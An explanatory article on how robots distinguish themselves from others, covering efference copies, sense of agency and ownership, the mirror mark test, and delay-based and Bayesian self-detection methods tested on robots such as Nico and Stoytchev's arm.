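# How robots tell themselves from others: sense of agency, mirror self-recognition and the minimal self

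## What it means for a robot to tell itself from everything else

In robotics, self-other distinction is the problem of sorting what a robot senses into what belongs to the robot or was caused by it, and what belongs to or came from anything else. People do this constantly, usually without noticing, but for a robot it is an engineering problem. It also involves a good deal of psychology and philosophy, because the same few ideas appear in theories of how animals perceive, why people feel in control of their own hands, and what the most basic kind of self might be.

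When a robot's camera shows an arm moving, the arm may be the robot's own, moved by its motors or pushed by a person, or it may belong to a second robot at the same bench. The robot may also be facing a mirror, in which case the arm in the picture is its own but appears where no part of the robot is. The pixels can look much the same in all of these cases, so the robot's software needs something besides the picture. The obvious candidates are the record of commands it just sent to its motors and the readings from its joints, both of which only this robot has.

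Animals need to make the same distinction, and their brains seem to learn it by acting. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* as one of five examples of how living things learn about the world through their own movement. They find this kind of learning largely missing from current AI systems that control bodies, which mostly train on data that somebody else collected.

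### Reafference and the efference copy

Biologists worked on this problem before roboticists did. A sense organ responds to a stimulus whatever its cause. When an eye turns, the image slides across the retina, just as it would if the eye stayed still and the room moved. *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950), by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, called sensory input caused by an animal's own movement *reafference* and input from any other source *exafference*. As Hoffmann (2018) explains in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt reversed the usual question of reflex research, which is how a sensation leads to a movement. They started from the command to move and asked what the nervous system does with the sensation that results.

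They proposed that the nervous system sends the command to the muscles and, at the same moment, a copy of it to the sensory side. The copy and the reafference cancel, and only the exafference goes on to perception. They called the copy the *efference copy* (efferent signals run out to the muscles, afferent signals run in from the senses). Roger Sperry, working on fish, proposed much the same thing in the same year under the name "corollary discharge". Neuroscientists now tend to use Sperry's term for the broader family of these signals, since many of them branch off well before the final command and are not exact copies.

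The best-known demonstration used a fly, which turns with a striped drum when the drum rotates around it. The fly can also turn of its own accord without this reflex pulling it back, even though its own turn sweeps the stripes across its eyes just as a moving drum would. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted the fly's head through 180 degrees, which reverses the direction in which the stripes appear to move, and the fly then circled endlessly. On their account, the reafference now had the wrong sign, so it added to the efference copy instead of cancelling it. But a year later Mittelstaedt pointed out that the fly's behaviour did not require an efference copy, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the fly uses one.

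The human evidence is harder to explain away. Hoffmann describes an experiment in which the physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and had them try to look to the right. Their eyes did not move, but they reported that the whole scene flipped briefly to the right. The principle predicts this, because the copy signals that the image will shift, but it does not. For the image to stay still while the eye turned right, the surroundings would have to move right too.

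### From a copy to a prediction

A literal copy of the command cannot cancel the sensation that the movement causes, because the two are different kinds of signal. Hoffmann points out that the command for an eye movement concerns the contraction of at least three pairs of muscles, while the result is a pattern of signals spread over the retina. A robot has the same mismatch, with commands in degrees of joint rotation and feedback in pixels. The command first has to be translated into the sensation it ought to produce. This is done by a *forward model*, which predicts the sensory result of an action or body state. Hermann von Helmholtz had already argued in the nineteenth century that the command to move the eyes serves to predict the motion on the retina, which can then be subtracted.

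The whole arrangement fits in three lines:

> motor command → motors → arm moves → **sensed feedback**
>
> copy of the command → forward model → **predicted feedback**
>
> sensed feedback − predicted feedback = **prediction error**

The prediction error is *e* = *s* − *f*(*x*, *u*), where *s* is what the sensors report, *f* is the forward model, *x* is the current state of the body and *u* is the command. Suppose the model predicts that a command will move the hand 40 pixels to the left, and the camera records 41. The one-pixel error is probably noise, so the robot can class the movement as its own. If the camera records 65, somebody has presumably pushed the arm, and the 25-pixel error roughly estimates how far the push moved it. The same subtraction can therefore both classify an event and remove the robot's own contribution from it.

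Psychologists use the same diagram to explain a feeling. According to the *comparator model*, an event is felt as self-caused when sensory feedback matches the prediction made from the motor command. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, states the ideal case: if the subtraction comes to zero, the movement went exactly as intended and the person attributes it to themselves. No real robot ever gets a zero. Cameras are noisy, gears have slack, and the forward model is itself only an approximation that the robot may have learned badly. A builder therefore has to choose how much error to tolerate. Too little tolerance and the robot disowns its own arm; too much and it claims its neighbour's. (Whether the model is right about human feeling is another matter, and it has serious critics.)

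### Agency, ownership and the minimal self

The vocabulary for distinguishing self from other comes largely from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher. His *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000) separates the *sense of agency* from the *sense of ownership*. The sense of agency is the sense that I am causing a movement or its effect. The sense of ownership is the sense that a body or body part is mine, whether or not I am moving it. Someone reaching for a cup has both senses at once and can't tell them apart. But when a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient still feels that the arm is theirs without feeling that they are raising it.

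Haggard describes patients with damage to the medial frontal part of the brain whose hand moves in response to nearby objects. They experience the movement as involuntary, although nobody else is moving the hand. This is one reason he insists on separating the *sense* of agency from the *fact* of agency (who did what) and from the *judgment* a person makes about that fact. People also sometimes make the opposite error, feeling that they did something they didn't do.

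Agency without ownership is more ordinary. Someone moving a cursor around a screen controls it completely but does not feel that it is part of their body. Some philosophers doubt that the two senses are as separate as these examples suggest. In *Reconstructing the minimal self*, de Haan and de Bruin (2010) argue that they influence each other and blend together.

These terms have slightly different meanings for robots. A roboticist who writes that a machine has a sense of agency normally means that it classifies an event as self-caused, which doesn't imply that the machine feels anything. Likewise, a robot's "sense of ownership" is usually an internal representation of where its body begins and ends. For a robot, *proprioception*, which in people means sensing the position and movement of one's own body, is mostly reading joint angles. *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the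 Minimal Self* (2021) treats such readings as a possible stand-in for what it calls "private" signals, which only the agent receives and only the agent's own body can produce. The appearance of an arm, by contrast, is public because anyone in the room can see it.

Gallagher and Haggard also place the comparison that gives rise to agency at different times, although both draw on the same tradition. In Gallagher's version, agency comes from matching what the agent intends with the copy of the command before the movement, and the later match with sensory feedback gives ownership. In Haggard's, agency depends on the match with feedback. If a robot sends a correct command but its arm is blocked halfway, Gallagher's early comparison would succeed and Haggard's would fail. The three-line diagram above shows Haggard's version.

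Both senses rest on the *minimal self*, the immediate, pre-reflective experience of being the subject of one's present experience and action, without memory or a life story. "Pre-reflective" means that the experience is there before anyone stops to think about it. Gallagher contrasts it with the narrative self, which has a past and a future and consists of the stories that a person and others tell about that person. Because the definition requires experience, a minimal self may be harder to build than its simplicity suggests. Gallagher noted in 2000 that putting one philosopher's version of it into a robot would mean dropping the part that makes the self a *conscious* subject, and how much of the self would then remain is a philosophical question as much as an engineering one.

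### The mark test

Mirrors entered the subject through research on chimpanzees. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup published a procedure for testing whether an animal could learn that its reflection was itself, which researchers have argued about since. He describes it in full in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He put young wild-born chimpanzees, one at a time, in a small cage in an otherwise empty room with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, bobbing and threatening. After two or three days they began using the mirror to pick food from their teeth and groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see.

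Gallup suspected that his interpretation would not convince others, so he added a test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the upper half of the opposite ear with a red dye, which he had first tried on his own skin to make sure that it had no smell and could not be felt. After the chimpanzees woke up, he counted how often they touched the marks without a mirror, as a baseline, and then brought the mirror back. Touches to the marks rose more than 25-fold, and some animals examined and sniffed the fingers they had used. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the dye in the same test, as did three species of monkey after up to three weeks of mirror exposure.

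In the *mark test*, an experimenter puts a mark on the subject where the subject can see it only in a mirror, then checks whether the subject uses the mirror to touch or inspect the mark. Researchers still dispute what passing the test shows about an animal's mind.

Beulah Amsterdam independently devised a version for infants, published in 1972, in which she put a spot of rouge on the child's nose. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*, explain that such studies date the onset of self-recognition to the age at which a child first tries to wipe off the spot, typically between 15 and 20 months. The infants are not anaesthetised, and Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, in *The Mirror Test*, call this a less rigorous version. Bard, Todd and colleagues, in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, trace how the animal and infant procedures diverged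 over the following thirty years. Anyone who reports that a robot has passed "the" mark test is therefore drawing on two traditions with different controls.

Passing is also only one point in a longer development. Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, starts from a level 0, at which a creature does not register that there is a reflection at all (a bird flying into a mirror), and puts five levels above it:

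- **Level 1, differentiation**, from birth: the infant distinguishes its own body and movements from other things.
- **Level 2, situation**, from about two months: the infant has a sense of where its body is in relation to what surrounds it.
- **Level 3, identification**, from about 18 months: the child takes the mirror image to be "me" and reaches for the mark.
- **Level 4, permanence**, from about three years: the child recognises itself in old pictures and recordings as well.
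- **Level 5, self-consciousness**, by four or five years: the child considers how it appears to other people.

The evidence for level 1 comes from newborns, who turn their heads toward a touch on the cheek. Rochat and a colleague found that day-old babies did this more for an experimenter's finger than for their own hand. When a baby touches its own cheek, the cheek feels the hand and the hand feels the cheek, a double sensation that no one else's finger can produce. The evidence on level 4 is stranger. Three-year-olds who see a sticker on their head in live video will reach up for it, but they don't when they watch a recording made three minutes earlier. One of them, seeing herself on a television, gave her own name, noticed the sticker, and asked why the girl on the screen was wearing her shirt.

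### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

A newspaper headline about a self-aware robot could refer to any of several things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The most modest ability is self-detection, which means identifying which sensed features or movements are one's own, without a detailed representation of one's body or appearance. The robot at the bench can do this if it can pick out the arm that moves when it sends a command. But detecting what moves on command is not enough to identify its body. When a robot pans its camera, every object in the picture shifts in step with its command, so if control were all that mattered, the whole room would be part of the robot. *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* makes this argument about human eyes. To identify its body, the robot must pick out the particular object that goes with its private signals,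 and continue to count that object as its own when it is at rest or when somebody else is moving it.

*Mirror self-recognition*, treating a mirror image as an image of oneself, also requires the robot to connect an image in one place with its own body in another. Infants can distinguish themselves from others before they can recognize themselves in a mirror. Rochat reports that babies of four and seven months respond differently to live video of themselves than to live video of an adult who copies their every move. By five or six months, babies also look longer at a recording of another baby than at one of themselves, so their own face is apparently familiar to them. Yet babies of that age take no notice of rouge on their own faces in a mirror. Knowing how mirrors work isn't enough either. Gallup notes that monkeys that see food or a person reflected will turn around to find the real thing,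 but still fail to recognize themselves.

Telling oneself from everything else can also mean experiencing oneself as a subject, which is the minimal self. Gallup took his chimpanzees' success to imply at least a rudimentary concept of self. For robots, *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* argues that a machine may well detect that it controls a mirror image without having developed a self. None of the behaviour described so far would settle whether a machine has one, since a programmer can write that behaviour in directly.

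A builder meets these tasks roughly in order of difficulty, and the sections below follow that order. The builder starts with the delay between a command and the movement it causes, then moves on to prediction, and then to mirrors, bodies that look alike, and marks. Someone judging the finished robot must then ask whether a simpler method would have passed the same tests, before asking whether the robot has a sense of agency or a self.

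## Learning the delay between a command and the movement seen

The simplest way for a robot to find its own arm in a camera picture requires no model of the arm. The robot sends a command to its motors and measures the time until something in the picture begins to move. It repeats this many times with random commands, which roboticists call *motor babbling*. The arm starts moving after about the same interval every time, because the same electronics, motors and camera are involved, whereas other things in the room start moving at times unrelated to the command. From these measurements, the robot estimates its *efferent-afferent delay*, the time between issuing a motor command and detecting the movement it causes. It can then count as itself anything that starts moving about that long after a command.

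The procedure relies on *temporal contingency*, a reliable timing relation between an agent's commands and a sensed event. The robot predicts only when something will start to move, which takes much less information than using a forward model to predict where the hand will go. This method can't distinguish two arms that start moving at the same time but swing in opposite directions.

### Nico's time window

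Michel, Gold and Scassellati (2004), in *Motion-Based Robotic Self-Recognition*, tried the method on Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University with a head, torso and arm. The delay between a command and the movement Nico saw averaged about 0.5 seconds, and the robot picked out the movements of its own body.

*Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (Gold and Scassellati, 2005) describes a version of the system in which software compares each camera image with the one before, draws a box around any region that has changed, and records how long after the command the box appeared. It keeps the middle 95% of these delays and uses their range as the window for self-caused movement. The window barely changed after about 20 measurements, or two minutes of training. The mean delay was around 0.6 seconds, and the window was almost 0.4 seconds wide, which leaves a good deal of time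 for something else to start moving.

The software discards the shortest and longest delays because some of them are mistakes. Camera noise can register as motion before the arm has moved, and a slight turn of the wrist may not show up until well after it has begun. A window wide enough to include all of these delays would accept almost any motion. With the narrower window, Nico misses some of its own movements, especially the subtle ones.

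The rule does not use appearance. A glove would change how Nico's hand looks but not its timing, so the robot would not need to relearn anything. A mirror doesn't change the timing either. In the 2004 work, Nico labelled the reflection of its moving hand as self, and Gold and Scassellati report that it did this as easily as it found the hand itself. But this is only self-detection, because the software does not record that one of the two moving things is an image of the other. The software also labels only the parts that are moving, which is why Gold and Scassellati expected Nico to fail the mark test.

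People could fool the system. Gold and Scassellati had a person shake her hand as soon as she saw Nico move, and the software labelled some part of her hand as self in 15 of 44 trials. A person whose hand starts moving inside the window looks, to this software, just like the robot. (A later method on Nico, the subject of the next section, weighs the whole history of an object's motion instead.)

Moving the head causes a different problem because the whole room appears to move at the expected delay after the command, as with the panning camera. Gold and Scassellati suggest avoiding this by telling the robot in advance which motors change its view. They point out that the human visual system does something similar when it masks the motion that rapid eye movements produce.

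### Watson's perfect contingency

The idea that timing could reveal the self comes from the psychologist John S. Watson, who studied infants. When a baby kicks, it sees its leg move every time. If it bats a toy, the toy also moves, but with a rhythm of its own, and if it smiles at its mother, she responds in her own way. Watson took a perfect contingency as a sign that the source is the infant's own body and an imperfect one as a sign that it lies outside. He considered stimuli with no contingency ambiguous. His chapter *Detection of self* (1994) limits the theory to what it calls the "existential self", a perceptual sensitivity that separates self from nonself at least for a moment. It leaves aside any concept the infant might have of itself.

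Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, sat five-month-olds in front of two televisions, one showing a live picture of their own legs and the other a recording of another baby's legs. All the babies wore the same yellow booties. The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby. In a second experiment, a large bib hid their legs and the figure was 66%, so they can't have been comparing the sight of their legs with the picture.

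A third experiment replaced the other baby with a recording of the same infant, made minutes earlier in the same clothes. The infants looked at the recording 69% of the time. The two screens differed only in whether the movements matched what the infants felt their legs doing, so five-month-olds evidently detect that match. But they may have used the direction and vigour of the kicks as well as their timing, so their task offered more cues than Nico's.

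Three-month-olds had no overall preference, but individual infants tended to favour one screen strongly. Bahrick and Watson suggest that attention may shift around this age from perfect contingency to the imperfect kind that other people provide. *The obscure object of desire* describes Gergely and Watson's later, similar proposal that infants have an innate "contingency detection module", which first establishes a representation of the bodily self and later orients them toward people. The 1985 experiments don't establish this, and Bahrick and Watson say explicitly that the infants might have responded to the match without perceiving the legs as their own.

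### Measuring the delay of a robot arm

Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, turned Watson's theory into an algorithm and tested it on a robot arm with six coloured markers attached. Only the shoulder, elbow and wrist could move, all in one vertical plane. A camera on a tripod tracked the markers at 30 frames a second, so the robot saw its arm as a handful of moving dots. The learning stage went as follows:

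1. The robot chose random target angles for one or more of its joints, moved toward them, and then chose again. It issued 500 commands in about 45 minutes, or roughly one every five seconds.
2. The software counted a marker as moving if it had shifted by more than 1.5 pixels in the previous tenth of a second. It smoothed the result over five frames to remove brief flickers.
3. Whenever a marker started to move, the software measured the time since the latest command and added one count to a histogram, whose bins were each one frame wide.
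4. At the end it discarded every bin less than half as tall as the tallest one and averaged the delays that remained.

Two runs with only the robot in view gave delays of 1.03 and 1.04 seconds. Stoytchev attributes the long delay to the arm's slow controller.

He then added a second moving arm. Since he owned only one, he flipped footage of it from another session and pasted it into the other half of the picture. The second arm's movements were unrelated to the first robot's commands, so the delays between them spread almost evenly across the histogram. They formed a low background under the peak from the robot's own movements, which the fourth step removed. The estimate stayed at 1.03 seconds. Adding six markers to the wall also made little difference, even though the arm kept passing in front of them and causing false detections of movement.

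The robot also needs to know how far a delay can stray from the average and still count. The spread of the histogram would be the natural guide, but it is unreliable here: with the outliers included it comes out too large, and after the trimming in step four it comes out too small. Stoytchev instead borrowed Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference that a person or animal can notice is a constant fraction of the thing they are judging. Estimates of that fraction for timing are about 30% in pigeons and between 10% and 25% in various other animals. He chose 25%. A movement is then on schedule if

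> |μ − *d*| / μ < 0.25,

where μ is the robot's learned delay and *d* is the delay just measured. For the classification tests he set μ to 1.035 seconds, so the window ran from 0.776 to 1.294 seconds. One consequence is that a robot twice as slow gets a window twice as wide, even if its timing is just as regular.

### Two indices for each marker

One well-timed movement could be a coincidence, so the robot keeps score for each marker. Watson (1997), in *Contingency and Its 2 Indexes Within Conditional-Probability Analysis*, recommends conditional probabilities for measuring contingency, in part because they provide two indices. One runs forward in time, from a behaviour to its consequence, and the other runs backward from the consequence to the behaviour. Stoytchev calculates a version of both:

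> necessity index *N* = *T* / *C*
>
> sufficiency index *S* = *T* / *M*

*C* is the number of commands the robot has issued, *M* is the number of times the marker has started to move, and *T* is the number of those movements that were on schedule. *N* therefore estimates how likely the marker is to move on schedule after a command. *S* estimates how likely it is, when the marker moves, that a command came at the right moment beforehand. If both exceed 0.75, a value Stoytchev found by experiment, the robot classes the marker as "self", and otherwise as "other".

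The names of the two indices are confusing, because a command that always leads to a movement would ordinarily count as *sufficient* for it, and Stoytchev's verbal definitions are the reverse of his formulas. This doesn't affect the results, because a marker must pass on both indices.

His worked example has two commands and three features:

| Feature | Commands (*C*) | Movements (*M*) | On schedule (*T*) | *N* | *S* | Class |
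|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | other |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | other |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/2 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 | self |

Feature 2 shows why the robot needs a second index. It moves at the expected time after every command, but it also moves at other times, as a curtain in a draught might. Using *N* alone, the robot would classify the curtain as part of itself. Using *S* alone could also mislead it, because something that moved only once in the whole session, and happened to do so at the right moment, would have a perfect *S* but an *N* close to zero.

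When Stoytchev first applied the formulas to the robot's own arm, part of the arm failed the test. The robot has three joints, and a command can move any combination of them, which makes seven types of command. The two markers nearest the shoulder move only when the shoulder does, in four of the seven types, so their *N* should be around 4/7, or 0.57, even with perfect timing. Watson hadn't faced this problem because he treated an infant's kick as a single kind of action. Stoytchev then calculated *N* separately for each type of command and required a value above 0.75 for at least one of them. He left *S* unchanged. All six markers then passed.

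Unlike Nico's window, this scoring lets the robot go on classing a marker as "self" at rest, because the marker keeps its two indices when the arm stops. The scoring is less reliable when somebody else moves the arm. Every push adds to *M* but adds to *T* only if it happens to fall inside the window. Even if the robot's own movements are all perfectly timed, *S* falls to the threshold once there has been one push for every three of them, and the robot would then stop classing the arm as "self". Stoytchev didn't test this, but it follows from the formula, and it illustrates the difference between agency and ownership. The indices measure whether the robot's commands cause a marker to move, which is a good guide to whether the marker is part of its body only if nobody else moves the arm.

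### A second robot, a mimic and a television

With the unrelated second arm in view, Stoytchev's method classified all twelve markers correctly. The robot's own markers scored at least 0.94 on *N* and 0.90 on *S*, while the other arm's scored at most 0.23 on *N* and between 0.10 and 0.12 on *S*. Chance alone would give an unrelated object an *S* of about 0.10, since the window is roughly half a second wide and a new command comes about every five seconds. The method therefore seems to have treated the second robot's movements as noise. It also classified the six markers on the wall as "other".

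Stoytchev next made the second arm copy every movement of the first after a delay of 20 frames (0.66 seconds). He was somewhat surprised to find this the easiest case. An unrelated arm sometimes moves at the right moment by chance, but the copying arm was late nearly every time. Its movements began about 1.69 seconds after each command, well after the window closed at 1.294 seconds, and none of its markers scored above 0.06 on either index.

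But the result depends on the length of the lag. The window extends 0.26 seconds past the robot's average delay, so a mimic that lagged by less than that would usually fall inside it. People take around a quarter of a second to react to something they see, which suggests that an alert person copying the arm could do quite well, as the person shaking her hand at Nico did, though Stoytchev did not test human mimics.

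For the last test, Stoytchev placed a television in view of the robot's camera, showing live video of the arm from a second camera. The markers on the screen move when the real ones do, so they should count as "self", but at first half of them scored too low on *S* because the screen was too small. The real markers were in view almost all the time, but the one nearest the end of the arm appeared on the television only 62% of the time, and the software was counting movements that were only partly visible. He corrected for this by checking each marker's visibility between a command and the end of the window. If the marker was visible in fewer than 80% of those frames, the software ignored it until the next command and left all three of the marker's counts unchanged.

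After the correction, five of the six television markers passed. The sixth, which was yellow, reached an *S* of only 0.64 because the software had trouble telling its colour on the screen from the wall behind it. Stoytchev describes the experiment as the first in which a robot detected itself on a television. He deliberately calls this self-detection rather than self-recognition. The robot gives the same label to a marker on its wrist and to the picture of that marker, and the two indices don't show which one is attached to it.

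### A mimic that is there from the start

In all of these classification tests the robot already had the right delay. When Stoytchev had it learn the delay with the mimic in view, the method failed. The histogram had two peaks, one at about 1.03 seconds from the robot's own arm and one at about 1.7 seconds from the mimic. Both were tall enough to remain after the trimming, so the software averaged across them and got 1.36 seconds, which matched neither arm.

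He didn't go on to classify markers with this wrong value; for the mimic test he put the correct 1.035 seconds back in. But one can work out what would probably have happened. A tolerance of 25% around 1.36 gives

> 0.75 × 1.364 = 1.02 seconds to 1.25 × 1.364 = 1.70 seconds.

The mimic's average delay of 1.69 seconds and the robot's own of 1.03 seconds would now both fall just inside the window. On averages alone, the robot would accept the mimic as part of itself. But both averages lie within about a hundredth of a second of an edge, which is less than one camera frame, and real delays vary. If they vary evenly around these averages, about half of each arm's movements would miss the window, neither arm would reach 0.75, and the robot would class everything in sight, including itself, as "other".

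Stoytchev regards the failure as unimportant because two independent robots will never perform the same movements for 45 minutes. That is true, but a screen showing the robot's own arm two-thirds of a second late would match its movements for as long as the screen was left on. The robot would then keep the wrong delay, because in his design it "imprints" on the value, remembering it irreversibly. He mentions that the robot could take the earlier of the two peaks, but he decided against this because animals trained with several delays learn the average. Taking the earlier peak would have worked for this mimic and for a lagging screen, but it would fail if the other mover regularly started first, as a person who has learned to anticipate the robot can.

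## Weighing three explanations: the robot, another agent or noise

A program that relies on a time window judges each movement separately. Nico's first program labelled an object "self" if it started to move at the right moment, whatever it had been doing a second earlier. As a result, the program mistook a person's shaking hand for the robot's own in about a third of trials. The delay isn't very distinctive either. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) points out that two robots of the same kind from the same manufacturer will have very similar delays.

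In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) used the same robot, Nico, with a new rule. Their program compares three explanations for all of an object's motion since it came into view: the motion is noise, Nico's own motors are producing it, or someone else is. A journal version followed in 2009.

### Three ways to explain a moving patch

About nine times a second, the program records whether each object in view is moving and whether Nico's motors are running. It compares the two within the same frame, without allowing for a delay.

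Each explanation then receives a *likelihood*, which is the probability of seeing exactly this sequence of moving and still frames if the explanation were true. The three differ in how probable they make motion in a given frame:

> inanimate: *P*(*r*), the same in every frame
>
> self: *P*(*m*|φ) if Nico's motors are running, *P*(*m*|¬φ) if they are not
>
> animate other: *b* × *P*(*m*|φ) + (1 − *b*) × *P*(*m*|¬φ)

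Here *m* stands for motion in the picture, φ for running motors and ¬φ for motors at rest. The probability of no motion is one minus the value shown.

For inanimate objects, Gold and Scassellati assume that apparent motion comes only from camera noise or from somebody dropping the object. *P*(*r*) is the chance of such an event in any one frame, and each frame is independent of the others. Under the "self" explanation, the frames are independent once the motor state is known. In both cases, the program multiplies the probabilities frame by frame.

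The third explanation treats another person as a second Nico whose motors the robot cannot read. The person is either active or at rest, and the robot must infer which from the motion it sees. This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state switches back and forth with fixed probabilities and an observer sees only its effects. The quantity *b* is the robot's running estimate of the probability that the person is active. It begins at 0.5, rises when the object moves and falls when it is still. Between frames, the program also adjusts *b* for the chance that the person has just started or stopped.

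Finally, the program multiplies each likelihood by a prior, or starting probability, and rescales the three results so that they add up to one. The priors are 0.8 for inanimate and 0.1 each for self and other. They matter little in the long run, but they keep the robot from judging a newly seen object too hastily.

### What a frame of motion is worth

After training, Nico's values were about 0.73 for *P*(*m*|φ), 0.11 for *P*(*m*|¬φ) and 0.02 for *P*(*r*). Suppose a new object moves in its first frame. Under the "other" explanation, the probability of this motion is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.42, whether or not Nico's motors are active. Under the "self" explanation, it is 0.73 if the motors are active and 0.11 if they are not.

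| Explanation | Prior | Prior × likelihood, motors running | Probability | Prior × likelihood, motors at rest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.23 |
| Self | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073 | 0.56 | 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 | 0.16 |
| Animate other | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 | 0.32 | 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 | 0.61 |

So a single frame of motion is enough to make "inanimate" the least likely explanation when the motors are running, and "animate other" the most likely when they are not. "Animate other" would also be the most likely explanation if a person lifted Nico's idle arm. It would be correct that someone else was causing the movement, but the arm would still be Nico's.

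A single frame does little to distinguish self from other, and further frames of continued motion add less than one might expect. Most of the evidence comes from the starts and stops. Gold and Scassellati do not print the probabilities of starting and stopping, but Nico's arm swept for about a second in every five. At nine frames a second, that gives roughly a 1 in 36 chance of starting in any frame at rest and a 1 in 9 chance of stopping in any frame of movement. With those figures, an arm that moves in all nine frames of a sweep raises the probability of "self" only to about 0.83, because the "other" explanation also predicts continued motion once *b* is high. When the motors stop and the arm stops with them, the probability of "self" reaches about 0.97 within half a second, because the hidden Markov model used for "other" cannot predict the stop.

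The same arithmetic explains why the robot does not reclassify a person as inanimate when they sit still for a while. Each still frame slightly favours "inanimate" over "other" (0.98 against about 0.87), but a moving frame favours "other" by up to thirty to one. A second of continuous movement therefore outweighs about 25 seconds of stillness.

### Learning the values without labels

Nobody tells Nico which object is its arm. The program estimates its three values by counting, and it weights each count by its current belief about what the object is. For motion with the motors running, the estimate is

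> *P*(*m*|φ) = (sum of *P*(self) over frames where the motors run and the object moves) / (sum of *P*(self) over all frames where the motors run)

and the sums cover every object in view. The formula for *P*(*m*|¬φ) uses the frames where the motors are at rest, and the one for *P*(*r*) weights all frames by the probability that the object is inanimate. An object that is probably the arm therefore contributes a lot to the self model, and a light fitting contributes very little.

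This looks circular, since the robot needs the values to classify the objects and the classifications to estimate the values. *Expectation maximisation*, a standard statistical method for such problems, alternates between the two steps and normally goes back over all the data each time. Gold and Scassellati's version updates as new data arrive and never revises its earlier judgements, which makes it slightly less accurate but lets it run in real time.

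Gold and Scassellati deliberately chose a bad starting point. All three values began at 0.5, weighted as if they came from 30 observations, or about three seconds of data. At 0.5 the three explanations make identical predictions, and the formulas include no link between the robot's motors and motion. The tie breaks because the arm moves more often when the motors run. As the counts diverge, the self model starts to fit the arm better than the others do, and the arm's later frames are then weighted more heavily. They were surprised at how reliably this worked.

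The program doesn't train the "animate other" model separately. Fitting a hidden Markov model properly would mean going over the whole record repeatedly, so the program copies *P*(*m*|φ) and *P*(*m*|¬φ) from the self model and takes the probabilities of starting and stopping from Nico's own motor record. People don't move like Nico, but Gold and Scassellati argue that a rough copy is enough, because people and Nico both tend to keep moving once they have started, and what separates self from other is the match with Nico's motors.

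### Four minutes with an arm, then a mirror

Nico spent four minutes watching its arm make random sweeping gestures, with no mirror in the room. Light fittings that the vision software had failed to remove also stayed in view, and students walked past in the adjacent hall. Gold and Scassellati then froze the learned values, so anything Nico did afterwards depended only on what it had learned from watching its arm directly.

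They then put a mirror in front of the robot and let it keep moving. Next, Nico watched Gold for two minutes while he sat and checked his watch, drank from a bottle of water and juggled. Gold couldn't see the robot's classifications during this time. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times, resetting all the values to 0.5 before each repetition.

In all 20 trials, Nico classified its mirror image as "self" and Gold as "animate other". It settled on "self" after one complete movement of the arm, roughly as expected from the worked figures, and on "animate other" within about two seconds. The errors came mostly from tracking. During training, the arm often left the field of view or the software cut it out of the picture wrongly. When the arm reappeared, the program treated it as a "new" object and had to classify it again, which it did quickly. Nico's confidence in its mirror image also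 dipped at regular intervals. Gold and Scassellati attribute this to a slight lag before the motors reach a speed that the camera can detect, during which the robot senses that its motors are running but sees a still arm.

The perfect score comes from a limited test. To avoid labelling every frame by hand, Gold and Scassellati recorded only the robot's classification of the largest object in the relevant part of the picture, so mistakes about smaller fragments wouldn't appear in the results. The only person they tested was Gold himself, who was not trying to copy the robot.

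Given what happened to the time window, the obvious test is a person who copies the robot. Stoytchev reports that someone who tried this did not confuse the 2009 version. With the learned values and the rough rates above, a mimic who started and stopped two frames (about 0.2 seconds) after Nico's motors would leave "self" and "other" about equally likely. At three frames, each sweep would favor "other" by roughly twelve to one. Someone who waits to see the arm move before reacting will usually be at least three frames late. But Nico swept its arm roughly every five seconds, so a person who picked up the rhythm could shorten the delay.

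Stoytchev's more basic objection is that the Bayesian models capture a probabilistic relationship when the robot needs a causal one. He argues that a robot can identify what it has caused only with a method that checks both necessity and sufficiency, as his does. This objection seems too strong in Nico's case. *P*(*m*|φ) measures how often motion accompanies the motors, and a low *P*(*m*|¬φ) counts against anything that also moves at other times, so the two values measure much the same things as his two indices. Both methods rest on statistics, and in both the reason to infer cause is that the robot itself starts the movements.

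### Does recognising oneself require understanding others?

Gold and Scassellati built the system partly to settle a dispute in psychology. Gallup argued that an animal needs some idea of how it appears to others before it can recognise its reflection. One piece of evidence is that infants begin to recognise themselves within a few months of first showing sympathy for someone who is upset. The rival theory is that the animal recognises itself by matching the movement it feels to the movement it sees. Nico has no concept of how it appears to others, but it still classified its reflection correctly. Gold and Scassellati conclude that mirror self-recognition does not necessarily require social understanding, and suggest that the mirror test may only measure how well an organism adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

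However, Nico does have a model of other people, and needs it. Without "animate other", Nico could choose only between "self" and "inanimate". A juggler who keeps moving while Nico rests fits "self" (0.11 per frame) more than five times better than "inanimate" (0.02), so the robot would soon mistake the juggler for itself. Still, this model of a person is very simple, amounting to a switch that is on or off. It contains nothing about what the other person sees or thinks, which Gallup's theory requires. Nico also gets it by copying its model of itself, whereas in Gallup's account an idea of how others see one must come before self-recognition. So the conclusion still holds, at least for the task that Nico performed.

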